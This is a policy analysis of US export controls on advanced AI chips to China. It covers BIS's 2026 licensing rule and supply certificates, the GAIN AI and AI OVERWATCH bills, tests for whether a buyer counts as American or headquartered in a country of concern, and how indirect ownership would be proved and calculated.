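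### Adding up licences and sellers

The text refers to "aggregate" exports, so a seller should count all its sales of a product together. The text is less clear about licences that BIS has approved but the seller has not yet used. A seller with a cap of 200,000 chips could file four applications for 75,000 each on the same day. Each application is under the cap, but together they total 300,000. The certificate concerns what total exports "will be", so the sensible reading is that the seller must include its other applications. BIS could remove the doubt by deducting every approval from a running balance for each product.

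Several companies may also export the same product. For example, Nvidia might sell 100,000 chips to a server maker in Texas, which builds them into machines for American customers. If both companies apply to export to China and both count those chips as US shipments, each could claim a cap of 50,000, letting China receive as many chips as the United States. The rule's text ties the cap to the product, so the two companies should share one allowance. Neither can see the other's exports, so BIS would have to add them up.

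Each product has its own cap. If US buyers have bought 400,000 H200s and 200,000 MI325Xs, China can buy 200,000 H200s and 100,000 MI325Xs. There is no overall limit, so each new qualifying product with US sales raises the total that China can buy.

### Where BIS's explanation differs from the rule

BIS published the rule with a preamble that explains it. The preamble differs from the regulatory text in places, and where they conflict, the regulatory text normally prevails.

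The preamble sets the cap at half of "the total product shipped", which suggests a count of chips, but the regulatory text measures the cap in TPP. For identical chips the result is the same. The regulatory text identifies a product by its specifications, so a slower version of a chip is probably a separate product with a cap based on its own US sales. If a version with 80 percent of the performance counted as the same product, a cap measured in TPP would allow 250,000 of them where a cap measured in chips would allow 200,000.

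BIS's summary limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule, but the regulatory text has no such condition. A seller could launch a new chip just under the performance limits, sell it to Americans for a few months, and argue that it qualifies for China.

The preamble also describes the certificate on delay as a forecast that the exports would not delay US orders. The regulatory text is stricter, because the seller promises not to ship if the exports would delay those orders.

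The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release announcing the rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), described yet another test for production capacity. Sellers would have to show that exports will not reduce capacity "currently available to U.S. customers". A seller that bought new capacity for China would pass that test easily, since US customers did not have that capacity before. The same seller might fail the test in the regulation itself if US customers would otherwise have received the new capacity.

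### Whether BIS checks the certificates

BIS has promised to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certificates by whatever methods it considers appropriate. It can decide which elements are relevant and how often to check them. It has not committed to publishing the results, and licence files are normally confidential, so BIS could audit every certificate or none without the public finding out.

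BIS can easily check some elements by comparing exports with customs filings and US shipments with the seller's sales ledger. Checking the certificate on delay requires the order book, and checking the one on foundry capacity requires production plans and help from TSMC.

Reports about other parts of the licensing process give some reason for doubt. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. In November the New York Times reported that the government had cleared New Matrix, a Beijing company, to assemble H200 servers. According to *NYT* (2026), Times of AI's account of that investigation, New Matrix had an empty office and ties to a blacklisted company.

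Neither report concerns the supply certificates. But visiting an office is much simpler than reconstructing a foundry's production schedule, so if BIS failed to notice that an office was empty, it may well have accepted the supply claims from the paperwork alone.

Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that BIS also approved sales to Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. This does not prove that any certificate was false, because the January rule bars military users as the export regulations define them, and a company can be on the Pentagon's list without meeting that definition.

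### Licences and shipments in 2026

Most of what the public knows about the licences comes from Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who used a legal power to release confidential records on 19 November. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) lists requests for 3.4 million chips and approvals for more than 879,000, about a quarter. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026, so some may predate the January rule.

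EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists many of the buyers:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |
| Total for these buyers | 272,000 | 300,000 |

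Seven of these nine approvals are for exactly 75,000 chips. That looks more like a standard limit on how many chips each buyer can get from each seller than a calculation of how many US buyers could spare.

The AMD total is hard to reconcile with the cap unless AMD has sold many of these chips in the United States. To export all 300,000, AMD would need to have shipped at least 600,000 of the same products for US use. Nvidia would need 544,000 US shipments to export its 272,000, and exporting the full 879,000 would require about 1.76 million. BIS should have the US figures, because applicants must provide them. If BIS applies the cap only to chips already exported, it could approve more than the cap allows and rely on sellers to stop before they exceed it.

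Requests exceeded approvals by about 2.5 million chips, but that gap does not show that BIS refused anyone because of US supply. Some applications may have been pending, and BIS may have cut or rejected others for security reasons. The committee's announcement does not break the figure down or mention any denial on supply grounds.

Few of the approved chips had shipped by mid-July. BIS's tables, dated 11 May, list the sales as "Approved, not shipped". On 14 July Kessler told the committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler's figure included Hong Kong.

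The main obstacle at that stage seems to have been China's import restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* attributes the first deliveries to China loosening an import block. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China was issuing import licences case by case and made each company keep most of its American-licensed allowance outside the mainland. Most of the chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

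Sales then rose sharply before they stopped. In the quarter ending in July, H200 shipments to Chinese customers made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. In the next quarter, ending 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation products, which include the H200. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 chips, less than a third of the Nvidia approvals in the table.

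On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive after Jensen Huang's resignation, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these products to China. She gave no reason, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), so the halt is not evidence that the supply certificate worked. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia also left the products out of its forecast for the next quarter.

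The rule's ability to give US buyers priority has therefore hardly been tested. For much of the year, China took so few of the chips that its purchases could take little supply from US buyers. A harder test would come if Beijing lifted its restrictions while US buyers were still waiting for chips.

### Making officials certify instead

The AI OVERWATCH Act would require BIS to make its own certification about US supply. Under S. 4456, the US Senate version of April 2026, BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application and the proposed licence at least 30 days before approving a sale. The period would be 60 days for submissions made between 10 July and 7 September, a window that includes the August recess.

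BIS and the other agencies that review export licences would certify that the sale will not harm the US defence industrial base, including the availability of chips for US persons. The test also covers high-bandwidth memory, which the January rule's foundry certificate does not.

The wording could mean that any loss of chips for Americans harms the defence industrial base, or that availability matters only where it affects defence suppliers. Under the narrower reading, a delay for a start-up making shopping software would not count. The bill's use of "including" favours the broader reading, but an official who wanted to approve a sale could defend the narrower one.

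BIS would also have to attach the "underlying analyses" that support its certification. This would improve oversight, because congressional staff could examine the reasoning before the sale went ahead. But the bill does not specify what the analyses must contain. It does not define a backlog or a normal lead time, or require BIS to obtain order books or foundry records, so an analysis that repeated the seller's assurances might satisfy it.

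BIS could do better by continuing to collect the January rule's supporting data and giving Congress its own assessment of that data. The committees could then ask, for example, how BIS knew that no American order was late or whether it had spoken to TSMC.

A separate certification would come closer to an overall cap. BIS would have to certify that the sale will not harm the US lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power. That comparison covers every product and seller, so it would avoid the problem of separate caps adding up. But it would require an estimate of all the computing power in China, including domestic and smuggled chips, whereas the 50 percent cap requires only shipping totals.

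The April text would also cancel existing licences for Chinese buyers, so the unused part of the 879,000 approvals would lapse. BIS would then have to deny every new application until 14 days after the Commerce Department and other agencies had sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The clause requiring the strategy sets no deadline.

These provisions may not become law in this form. WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026) and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported that the Act is in the US House of Representatives defence bill. But the 18-month limit that Chris McGuire described for the Blackwell ban is not in the April text, so the supply certification could have changed too. If the final law requires a certification but not the analyses behind it, Congress would be unable to check the certification.

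## Which buyers count as US companies under each legal test

Existing law and the chip bills contain four tests of whether a buyer is American, or at least not Chinese. The tests are based on where a company is registered or present, where it or its parent has its headquarters, where the chips will run, and who owns the company. A Delaware company that belongs to a Chinese group counts as American under the registration test but Chinese under the headquarters test. The GAIN AI Act uses registration to determine who gets priority and headquarters to determine who has to wait.

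### Registration or presence in the United States

S. 3150, the Senate's GAIN AI bill, gives priority to "United States persons" without defining the term. The bill would become part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so that law's definition would apply. That definition, in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, covers US citizens and certain other protected individuals, such as refugees. It also covers any company "organized under the laws of the United States" or of a state or territory, and "any person in the United States".

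This definition does not depend on ownership. A Chinese group's Delaware subsidiary is a US person from the day it is registered. The phrase "any person in the United States" is broader because the law counts companies and governments as persons. A French company with a branch in Dallas can therefore qualify without setting up a US subsidiary. A foreign government's trade office in Washington can also qualify if the phrase is read literally.

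The definition's breadth suits its original purpose, which was mainly to impose duties, because a broad definition makes duties harder to escape. The law's statement of policy calls for controls on "specific activities of United States persons, wherever located", to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction, among other aims. S. 3150 uses the same definition to grant a benefit, so its breadth lets more buyers claim that benefit.

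It also weakens the bill's equal-pricing rule, which forbids sellers from giving "foreign persons" better terms than US ones. Under the law, a company is foreign only if it is neither incorporated in the United States nor organized to do business there. The Chinese group's Delaware subsidiary is not a foreign person, so a seller could charge it less than other American buyers without breaking the rule.

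But the definition leaves out some companies that most people would call American. If a US company buys chips through a subsidiary registered in Malaysia, that subsidiary is not a US person, even if the US company owns all of it. The same law's provisions on foreign boycotts define a US person more broadly, to include a foreign subsidiary "controlled in fact" by an American company.

Congress has also written nationality tests based on ownership. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for a law on international compensation claims, a company is a US national only if US citizens own at least 50 percent of it. That test would exclude the Chinese group's subsidiary from priority, but every listed company that wanted chips would have to determine its shareholders' citizenship.

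### Headquarters of the buyer or its parent

The test for who has to wait is stricter. S. 3150 requires a licence to export chips to any entity "located or headquartered in" a country of concern, or whose "ultimate parent company" is headquartered in one. The AI OVERWATCH Act uses the same words. Since November 2023, BIS has applied a similar test to companies from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

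The test is meant to stop Chinese companies from buying chips abroad that they cannot import. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the approach novel but thought it would probably work against Chinese cloud providers with data centres outside China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Asked to Hold off on Cloud Export Controls, Clarify Chip Rules* (2024).

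It does not apply inside the United States. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) confirms that even the agency's worldwide controls exclude shipments into the country. The Delaware subsidiary can therefore buy Blackwell chips for a data centre in Virginia without an export licence. Neither Senate bill would change this.

Under S. 3150's wide definition of a US person, a Chinese company's US subsidiary could get priority over its parent. Suppose a seller agrees to export 10,000 chips to a group in Beijing and publishes the required notice. If the group's Delaware subsidiary responded, the seller would have to supply it first. The chips would stay in the United States, but the parent might still use them over a network. A late order from the subsidiary would also count as a US backlog, which could block the seller's exports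 to every other Chinese buyer.

Congress could fix this with a short amendment denying priority to any US person whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in a country of concern. BIS would struggle to do the same through guidance, because the statute defines who is a US person. The AI OVERWATCH Act needs the same change, because its supply certification concerns the availability of chips for "United States persons" and so protects the Delaware subsidiary too.

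### End use in the United States

The January 2026 rule bases its 50 percent cap on chips shipped for "end use in the United States", regardless of the buyer's nationality or who owns the data centre. If the Delaware subsidiary buys 10,000 H200s for use in Virginia, sellers can export another 5,000 to China. The parent could buy those too, for a total of 15,000. If an American company buys 10,000 for use in Malaysia, the purchase does not raise the cap.

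This test suits a government that wants computing capacity on American soil, where its courts and inspectors can reach the machines. It works less well for helping American companies compete, since many of them also serve customers from data centres abroad.

S. 3150 puts no such condition on its right of first refusal, so a Delaware company could claim chips that a Chinese buyer wanted and install them in Johor, as long as it had any export licence it needed. The January rule's protection against delay would not cover that order.

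### The trusted United States person

Both Senate bills would also create a "trusted United States person" status, which BIS would grant to companies that meet standards on ownership, location and security. These companies could run chips in most foreign countries without certain licences. The company would have to keep ownership and control of the chips once they were in operation, though the AI OVERWATCH Act would also allow its subsidiary to do so.

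S. 3150 sets two numerical limits on a company. A country-of-concern entity may hold "not more than 10 percent of the ultimate beneficial ownership" of the company, directly or indirectly. Beneficial owners are the actual owners, who may differ from those named on the register. The company also may not "transfer or install a majority of its aggregate total processing performance" outside the United States.

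The ownership limit in S. 3150 has a gap because it applies to holdings by "any entity". Three unrelated Chinese funds with 9 percent each could argue that none of them exceeds the limit, though together they own 27 percent. The AI OVERWATCH Act closes the gap by setting the limit at "an aggregate 10 percent".

Despite its name, the test limits only ownership from China and other countries of concern, so a company can pass it without any American shareholders. An Abu Dhabi fund could own all of a Delaware cloud company, and the company could still qualify, because the United Arab Emirates is not a country of concern under either bill. Some investors registered elsewhere do count towards the 10 percent limit, such as a Cayman fund that does most of its business in China.

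The location limit measures computing power, so it depends on where a company puts its best chips. A company with 60,000 Blackwell B200s in Texas and 100,000 H200s in Malaysia has 62.5 percent of its chips abroad. But each B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, against 15,800 for an H200:

Share abroad = (100,000 × 15,800) ÷ (100,000 × 15,800 + 60,000 × 36,000) ≈ 42%

Neither bill specifies whether a company's total includes chips that its subsidiaries own. If BIS counted only the parent's chips, a company could put its foreign data centres into subsidiaries and pass the test with most of its computing power abroad.

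Each year the company would need an audit or an attestation that it still met these conditions. The company makes the attestation itself, so BIS could run the scheme without any outside inspection. The AI OVERWATCH Act adds know-your-customer standards and security rules for remote access, chip repair and chip disposal. It also requires BIS to consider extending the exemption to certain allied countries.

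S. 3150's exemption may also fail to cover the main requirement it was meant to waive. It waives licence requirements under sections 742.4 and 744.23 of the export rules, but in January 2025 BIS had moved its headquarters-based requirement for the most powerful chips into section 742.6, as part of a new worldwide requirement. Read literally, the bill would leave that section in force for trusted companies. The AI OVERWATCH Act, by contrast, names section 742.6.

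Buyers do not need trusted status or BIS approval to claim chips under S. 3150's right of first refusal. The bill therefore applies its ownership test when an American company wants to run chips in Malaysia, but not when a company asks to buy ahead of a foreign buyer.

### Five buyers under the four tests

Suppose the Chinese group's Delaware subsidiary runs its chips in Virginia, and Gulf state funds own 30 percent of a US cloud provider with most of its data centres in Ohio. The table compares these two buyers with three others.

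| Buyer | United States person? | Headquarters in a country of concern? | End use in the United States? | Eligible for trusted status? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese group | Yes | Yes, through its parent, but it needs no licence for chips used in Virginia | Yes | No |
| US cloud provider with Gulf state investors | Yes | No | Yes, for chips in Ohio | Yes, if it meets the security standards |
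| Start-up run from California under a Cayman parent | Yes if a US-registered company buys; arguable if the parent buys | No | Yes, if it runs the chips in the US | Depends on who owns the parent |
| US company's data centre in Malaysia | Yes if the US company buys; no if a Malaysian subsidiary buys | No | No | Yes, if most of the company's computing power is in the US |
| European company's data centre in Texas | Yes | No | Yes | Possible for a US subsidiary; unlikely for a parent with most of its chips in Europe |

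The Chinese-owned buyer with a data centre in Virginia gets priority under S. 3150 and counts as domestic demand under the January rule, while the American company that buys through its Malaysian subsidiary gets neither advantage. The American company could get priority under S. 3150 by placing the order itself and letting the subsidiary run the machines, because priority depends on which company is named as the buyer.

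The Cayman start-up can solve its problem the same way, by buying through its Californian company. Its headquarters could be in the Cayman Islands or California, but neither is in a country of concern, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the result under that test. Its investors matter more. If Chinese venture funds own 15 percent of the Cayman parent, the start-up can still claim chips ahead of a buyer in Shenzhen, but the aggregate limit prevents it from becoming a trusted United States person.

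A rule meant to put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones should probably require US registration and exclude companies whose ultimate parent is in a country of concern. The European company's Texas subsidiary would keep its priority, which is reasonable if Congress wants foreign allies to build data centres in the United States. Adding a domestic end-use condition would keep the chips in the country at first, but it would take priority away from American companies building abroad. Congress would have to decide whether to protect American companies or American data centres, and S. 3150 does not specify which.

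### How BIS decides where a company is headquartered

The glossary of the export rules, BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, had no entry for "headquartered" in August 2026. Without a definition, BIS has to judge each company on its facts, probably including where it is registered, where its directors meet and where its senior executives work.

When BIS introduced the headquarters test in October 2023, it asked for comments on its definition of headquarters and on whether sellers could get the information they needed. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) replied that BIS could choose either an objective test, such as place of incorporation, or a subjective one that weighed several connections to a country. The association preferred incorporation, which sellers can look up.

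Using only a company's place of registration to decide where it is headquartered would be easy but would defeat much of the rule's purpose. The listed parent companies of Alibaba and Tencent are registered in the Cayman Islands, so their data centres in Malaysia would fall outside the headquarters test.

Lenovo, which has main offices in Beijing and North Carolina, told BIS that the test is hard to apply to companies with two headquarters. Export Compliance Daily reported that Lenovo wanted BIS to exempt some companies with a parent in a restricted country if nobody there directed their daily operations. The US-China Business Council, a trade group, complained that "headquartered" could cover even companies with minority Chinese ownership. It asked for measurable criteria and a regularly updated list of restricted companies. A list would help sellers, but a corporate group can register a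 new subsidiary faster than BIS can add it to the list.

BIS has written more exact nationality tests for other purposes. Under its glossary, a Canadian firm counts as a Canadian airline only if foreigners own no more than 40 percent of its stock and its chairman and at least two-thirds of its directors are Canadian citizens. A similar definition for chip buyers would give sellers specific criteria to check, though owners could structure a company to fall just within the limits.

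An owner can already change the answer under some readings of "headquartered". Suppose a group in Shenzhen owns a cloud company in Malaysia:

| What the owner changes | Result if registration decides | Result if management decides |
|---|---|---|
| Re-registers the group in Singapore but leaves its managers in Shenzhen | No longer restricted | Still restricted |
| Moves the group's directors and executives to Singapore but keeps its Chinese registration | Still restricted | No longer restricted |
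| Puts a Singapore holding company above the group, with its own board there | No longer restricted | Depends on who really runs the holding company |
| Sells the Malaysian company to an independent Singapore investor | No longer restricted | No longer restricted, unless Shenzhen still runs it |

The test covers the buyer and its ultimate parent but not the companies between them, so a group could avoid it by adding a holding company at the top. If BIS accepted that the holding company's headquarters were in Singapore, the Malaysian company could escape the test while its immediate parent stayed in Shenzhen. Selling the Malaysian company to the group's wealthy founder could also avoid the test, because the company may then have no parent company, even if the founder lives in China.

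A management test is harder to evade, because moving executives costs more than filing papers. But it is also harder to check, since a seller can look up a registration in minutes but may have to take the customer's word for who makes the decisions. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked whether a statement on a customer's website would be enough, and whether sellers would have to check again later, since headquarters can move without notice. It also asked BIS to define "control" if that would determine who counted as a parent. Even with a definition, sellers would still need a way to trace and document that control.

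The January 2026 rule also uses the undefined term. It requires licence applicants to list remote users whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or one of several other countries (BIS 2026), so the same uncertainty now affects customers who rent chips as well as those who buy them.

### The guidance of 31 May 2026

For about a year, chip sellers were also unsure whether the headquarters test still applied to the most powerful chips. BIS had introduced the test in November 2023 as a separate restriction on certain buyers. The confusion began in January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips into its new worldwide licence requirement.

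In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, but it did not make clear whether the older restriction, now part of the same provision, still applied. A seller could argue that BIS had stopped enforcing the whole provision, and that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could therefore buy chips without a licence. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* traces this loophole to the announcement.

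BIS's January 2026 rule strongly suggested that the agency disagreed. The rule kept a presumption of denial for sales to foreign units of companies headquartered in China, which would make little sense if those sales needed no licence. But the rule concerned H200-class exports to China and did not directly address the question about enforcement.

On 31 May 2026, BIS stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that sellers still needed a licence for "all destinations outside the United States" if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS said the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had never included these buyers, because the restriction on them was older than the rule.

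On 17 June, BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also covered products containing the chips, so a server maker could not avoid it by selling finished machines.

There is no public count of the chips that Chinese companies' foreign units bought in the meantime. Michael West Media's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip sales to Chinese firms* quotes an estimate of hundreds of thousands from one unnamed industry source with knowledge of the supply chain. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, points to a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries operate. But American, European and local companies were also building data centres there, so the surge does not show how many chips went to Chinese buyers.

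An Nvidia official told reporters that the guidance changed nothing for the company. The official said the Commerce Department had already imposed the licence requirement on Nvidia in a letter, so it could not ship the chips. The letter would not necessarily cover server makers and distributors that had already bought Nvidia's chips, because BIS's letters to individual companies normally bind only their recipients. Chips could therefore have reached Chinese subsidiaries even if Nvidia followed its instructions.

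FDD infers from the guidance that American firms had sold chips illegally. The guidance does not identify any illegal sale, but it directs companies to the procedure for disclosing their own violations. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, recommends that companies recheck past sales if they read the 2025 announcement as a wider relaxation. A seller that read it that way could argue that BIS had misled it, while BIS could reply that it never withdrew the 2023 restriction.

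Chinese companies can keep using many of the chips they bought. BIS told "bona fide operators" of data centres that, until further notice, the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing chips. BIS did not define the term, as Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out to clients. FDD wanted BIS to start revoking access to unlawfully acquired chips, and objected that the guidance gave sellers no new duty to check whether their orders were going to Chinese subsidiaries.

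The gap matters for priority because the American rules attach their conditions to licence applications. A seller that believed it needed no licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia would not apply for one, so it would not certify anything about US supply. Both Senate bills would put the headquarters test into statute, so BIS could not drop it when withdrawing an unpopular regulation. Neither bill defines "headquartered", so sellers and BIS could still disagree about which buyers the test covers.

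## How a buyer's ownership and control would be proved

A certificate of incorporation is enough to show that a company is a United States person, and S. 3150, the Senate's GAIN AI bill, requires nothing more of companies claiming chips. The other tests require more than a certificate. Under the headquarters test, a seller must identify the buyer's ultimate parent. To become a trusted United States person, a company must show what share of it is owned by investors from countries of concern.

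On 19 November 2026, sellers gained another reason to prove that their customers are American, because BIS began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule exempts some buyers with headquarters, or an ultimate parent headquartered, in the United States, as long as the seller reports the transaction. A seller that misidentifies a buyer's ultimate parent could export chips without a required licence.

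### What company papers can prove

Suppose a cloud company in Nevada applies for trusted status. It has a Delaware charter and American managers. A Cayman investment fund holds 15 percent of its shares, and a company in Shanghai holds 60 percent of the fund.

The easiest evidence to obtain is a signed statement that the Nevada company meets the 10 percent limit. If the signer lied, prosecutors could charge them. But the finance director may sign a false statement in good faith after dealing only with the fund's manager and never seeing a list of the fund's investors. BIS would learn more from a form that required the company to name every large shareholder and that shareholder's own owners, because the signer would have to find out who they were or admit to not knowing.

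Incorporation papers come from a state office, which makes them harder to fake. They prove that the company exists and show where it registered. Delaware's papers list the company's registered agent and the number of shares it may issue, but not its shareholders. A Delaware corporation must name its directors in an annual report, but a limited liability company does not file one.

The shareholder register would show the Cayman fund and its 15 percent. The company keeps this register itself, so a checker should compare it with the investment agreements and bank records of who paid for the shares. Even an accurate register may name a nominee, a person or firm that holds shares for someone else. The US aircraft registry has the same weakness. In 2014 a business jet registered to the Bank of Utah turned up at Tehran's airport. The bank held legal title as trustee, so the registry did not show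 who was behind the flight.

To trace the beneficial owners, the checker must get the register of each corporate shareholder, then the registers of that shareholder's owners, and so on until it reaches individuals, a government or a widely held listed company. In the Nevada case, two steps are enough to find the Shanghai company. But fund managers often promise their investors confidentiality, and the Nevada company cannot force the fund to name them. BIS has warned exporters about opaque ownership structures and poor access to ownership data in some jurisdictions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Warns Industry About Added Compliance Obligations for New 50% Rule* (2025).

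Although an incomplete trail does not prove Chinese ownership, BIS could reasonably withhold trusted status until the company completes it, because the company is asking for a benefit. The company could then use its next investment agreement to require new shareholders to disclose their owners.

### The register that no longer covers US companies

A government register of beneficial owners would save some of this work, and the United States briefly had one. Congress created it in 2021 through the Corporate Transparency Act. From January 2024, tens of millions of companies had to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network which individuals owned or controlled them. Courts interrupted the requirement the following winter and lifted the last of their orders in February 2025. In March 2025, however, the Treasury stopped enforcing the requirement against US companies and exempted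 them.

FinCEN made the exemption permanent on 11 August 2026 and announced that it would delete information that US persons had already filed. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction must still report, and they report only their non-US owners. A Cayman company that registers in California may therefore have to report its Chinese owners, but a Chinese group's Delaware subsidiary does not have to report its owners.

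Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October to overturn the exemption and stop FinCEN from deleting the old records. They say 99.9 percent of businesses are now exempt (Nguyen, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration's Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats*). If the states win, US companies may have to report again, but according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026), it is unclear whether the deletion has already begun.

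The full register would still have been a poor way to check a 10 percent limit. It defined a beneficial owner as someone with at least 25 percent of a company or "substantial control" over it, according to Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026). A 15 percent stake alone would not have put anyone behind the Cayman fund on the register. The original rules also exempted listed companies and many large private ones, which probably include most of the biggest chip buyers. The register would have been more useful for spotting small shell companies.

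Banks still have to identify the beneficial owners of many corporate customers. They had hoped to use FinCEN's database for this, according to *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026). A chip buyer could authorise its bank to confirm the ownership information the bank holds, but that information may be old. A FinCEN order of February 2026 lets a bank check only when a customer opens its first account, when information casts doubt on the earlier answers, or when the bank's own risk procedures call for another check. State law adds little so far. New York's LLC Transparency Act has taken effect, but its scope is narrower than lawmakers first intended (Pillsbury, 2026).

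The Commerce Department collects ownership data at a more useful threshold. When a foreign investor acquires at least 10 percent of the voting rights in a US business, that business generally has to report the deal to the department's Bureau of Economic Analysis. But by law these reports can be used only for statistical work, so BIS cannot use them to check chip buyers. A company seeking trusted status could choose to provide its own copy.

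### The arithmetic of indirect ownership

Once the checker has found the Shanghai company, the result depends on how BIS counts its stake. One method multiplies the percentages along the chain:

60% × 15% = 9%

Under one method, the Nevada company passes. The other method treats the fund as Chinese because a Chinese company owns most of it, and attributes the fund's whole 15 percent stake to China, so the Nevada company fails.

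The limit in S. 3150 applies to "ultimate beneficial ownership", which could support either method. If the phrase refers to the share of the company's value that ultimately belongs to Chinese owners, BIS should multiply the stakes along the chain. But the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses "ultimate beneficial owner" for whoever is at the top of a chain of majority holdings. By that definition, the Shanghai company is the ultimate beneficial owner of the fund's entire 15 percent.

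The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, has long used a version of the second method. A company is off limits if sanctioned owners together hold 50 percent or more of it, and OFAC then treats that company as a sanctioned owner in its own right. Lawyers call this a light switch, because each company in the chain is either on or off. Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) gives two examples of the results. If a sanctioned company owns 50 percent of a second company, which owns 50 percent of a third, the third is off limits, although multiplying gives only 25 percent. But suppose the sanctioned company owns 49 percent of the second, the second owns 60 percent of the third, and the sanctioned company owns the other 40 percent of the third directly:

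(49% × 60%) + 40% ≈ 69%

The third company escapes, because the second is just below 50 percent and OFAC disregards its stake, leaving only the direct 40 percent.

The same problem would affect a 10 percent limit. The table applies both methods to a Chinese company's interest in a US buyer.

| What the Chinese company holds | Multiplying | Light switch |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of a fund that holds 15% of the buyer | 9% | 15% |
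| 49% of a fund that holds 30% of the buyer | 14.7% | 0% |
| 60% of a fund that holds 12% of the buyer, plus 3% of the buyer directly | 10.2% | 15% |
| 51% of the first of three companies, each holding 51% of the next and the last holding 51% of the buyer | 6.8% | 51% |

An investor who knows which method BIS uses can design an ownership structure that passes. Multiplication works especially badly for long chains. In the last row, the Chinese company controls the buyer because it can outvote everyone else at every level, yet its calculated share is below 10 percent. The light switch method flags that chain but not a fund in which the Chinese stake is 49 percent. BIS could calculate both figures and use the higher one, which would put the Chinese company over the 10 percent limit in all four rows.

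Companies that own shares in each other complicate the sum. Suppose a Chinese company owns 40 percent of a fund, the fund owns 24 percent of the buyer, and the buyer owns 30 percent of the fund. Multiplying 40 by 24 percent gives 9.6 percent. But the buyer's stake in the fund gives the Chinese company an additional interest in the fund. If *f* is its total share of the fund and *b* is its total share of the buyer, then:

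*f* = 0.40 + 0.30*b*

*b* = 0.24*f*

Solving the two equations gives *b* ≈ 10.3 percent, just over the limit.

An ownership test would need to specify when to count shares that an investor could get by converting a loan. An investor with 8 million of a company's 100 million shares owns 8 percent. If it also holds a loan that it can convert into 15 million new shares at any time, it could raise its stake to 23 million of 115 million shares, or 20 percent, whenever it chose. US securities rules generally count shares that an investor can acquire within 60 days. BIS could adopt that rule, but an investor could then avoid it by agreeing to a conversion date 61 days away and repeatedly postponing it.

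### The suspended Affiliates Rule

In September 2025, BIS tried to make exporters trace ownership. Until then, its restrictions on a blacklisted company generally did not extend to a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS had listed it too, so a blacklisted Chinese company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary in Malaysia. The Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which blacklisted owners together held at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. The rule applied to owners on three lists: the Entity List of companies that BIS considers a security risk, a list of military end users, and parts of the Treasury's sanctions list.

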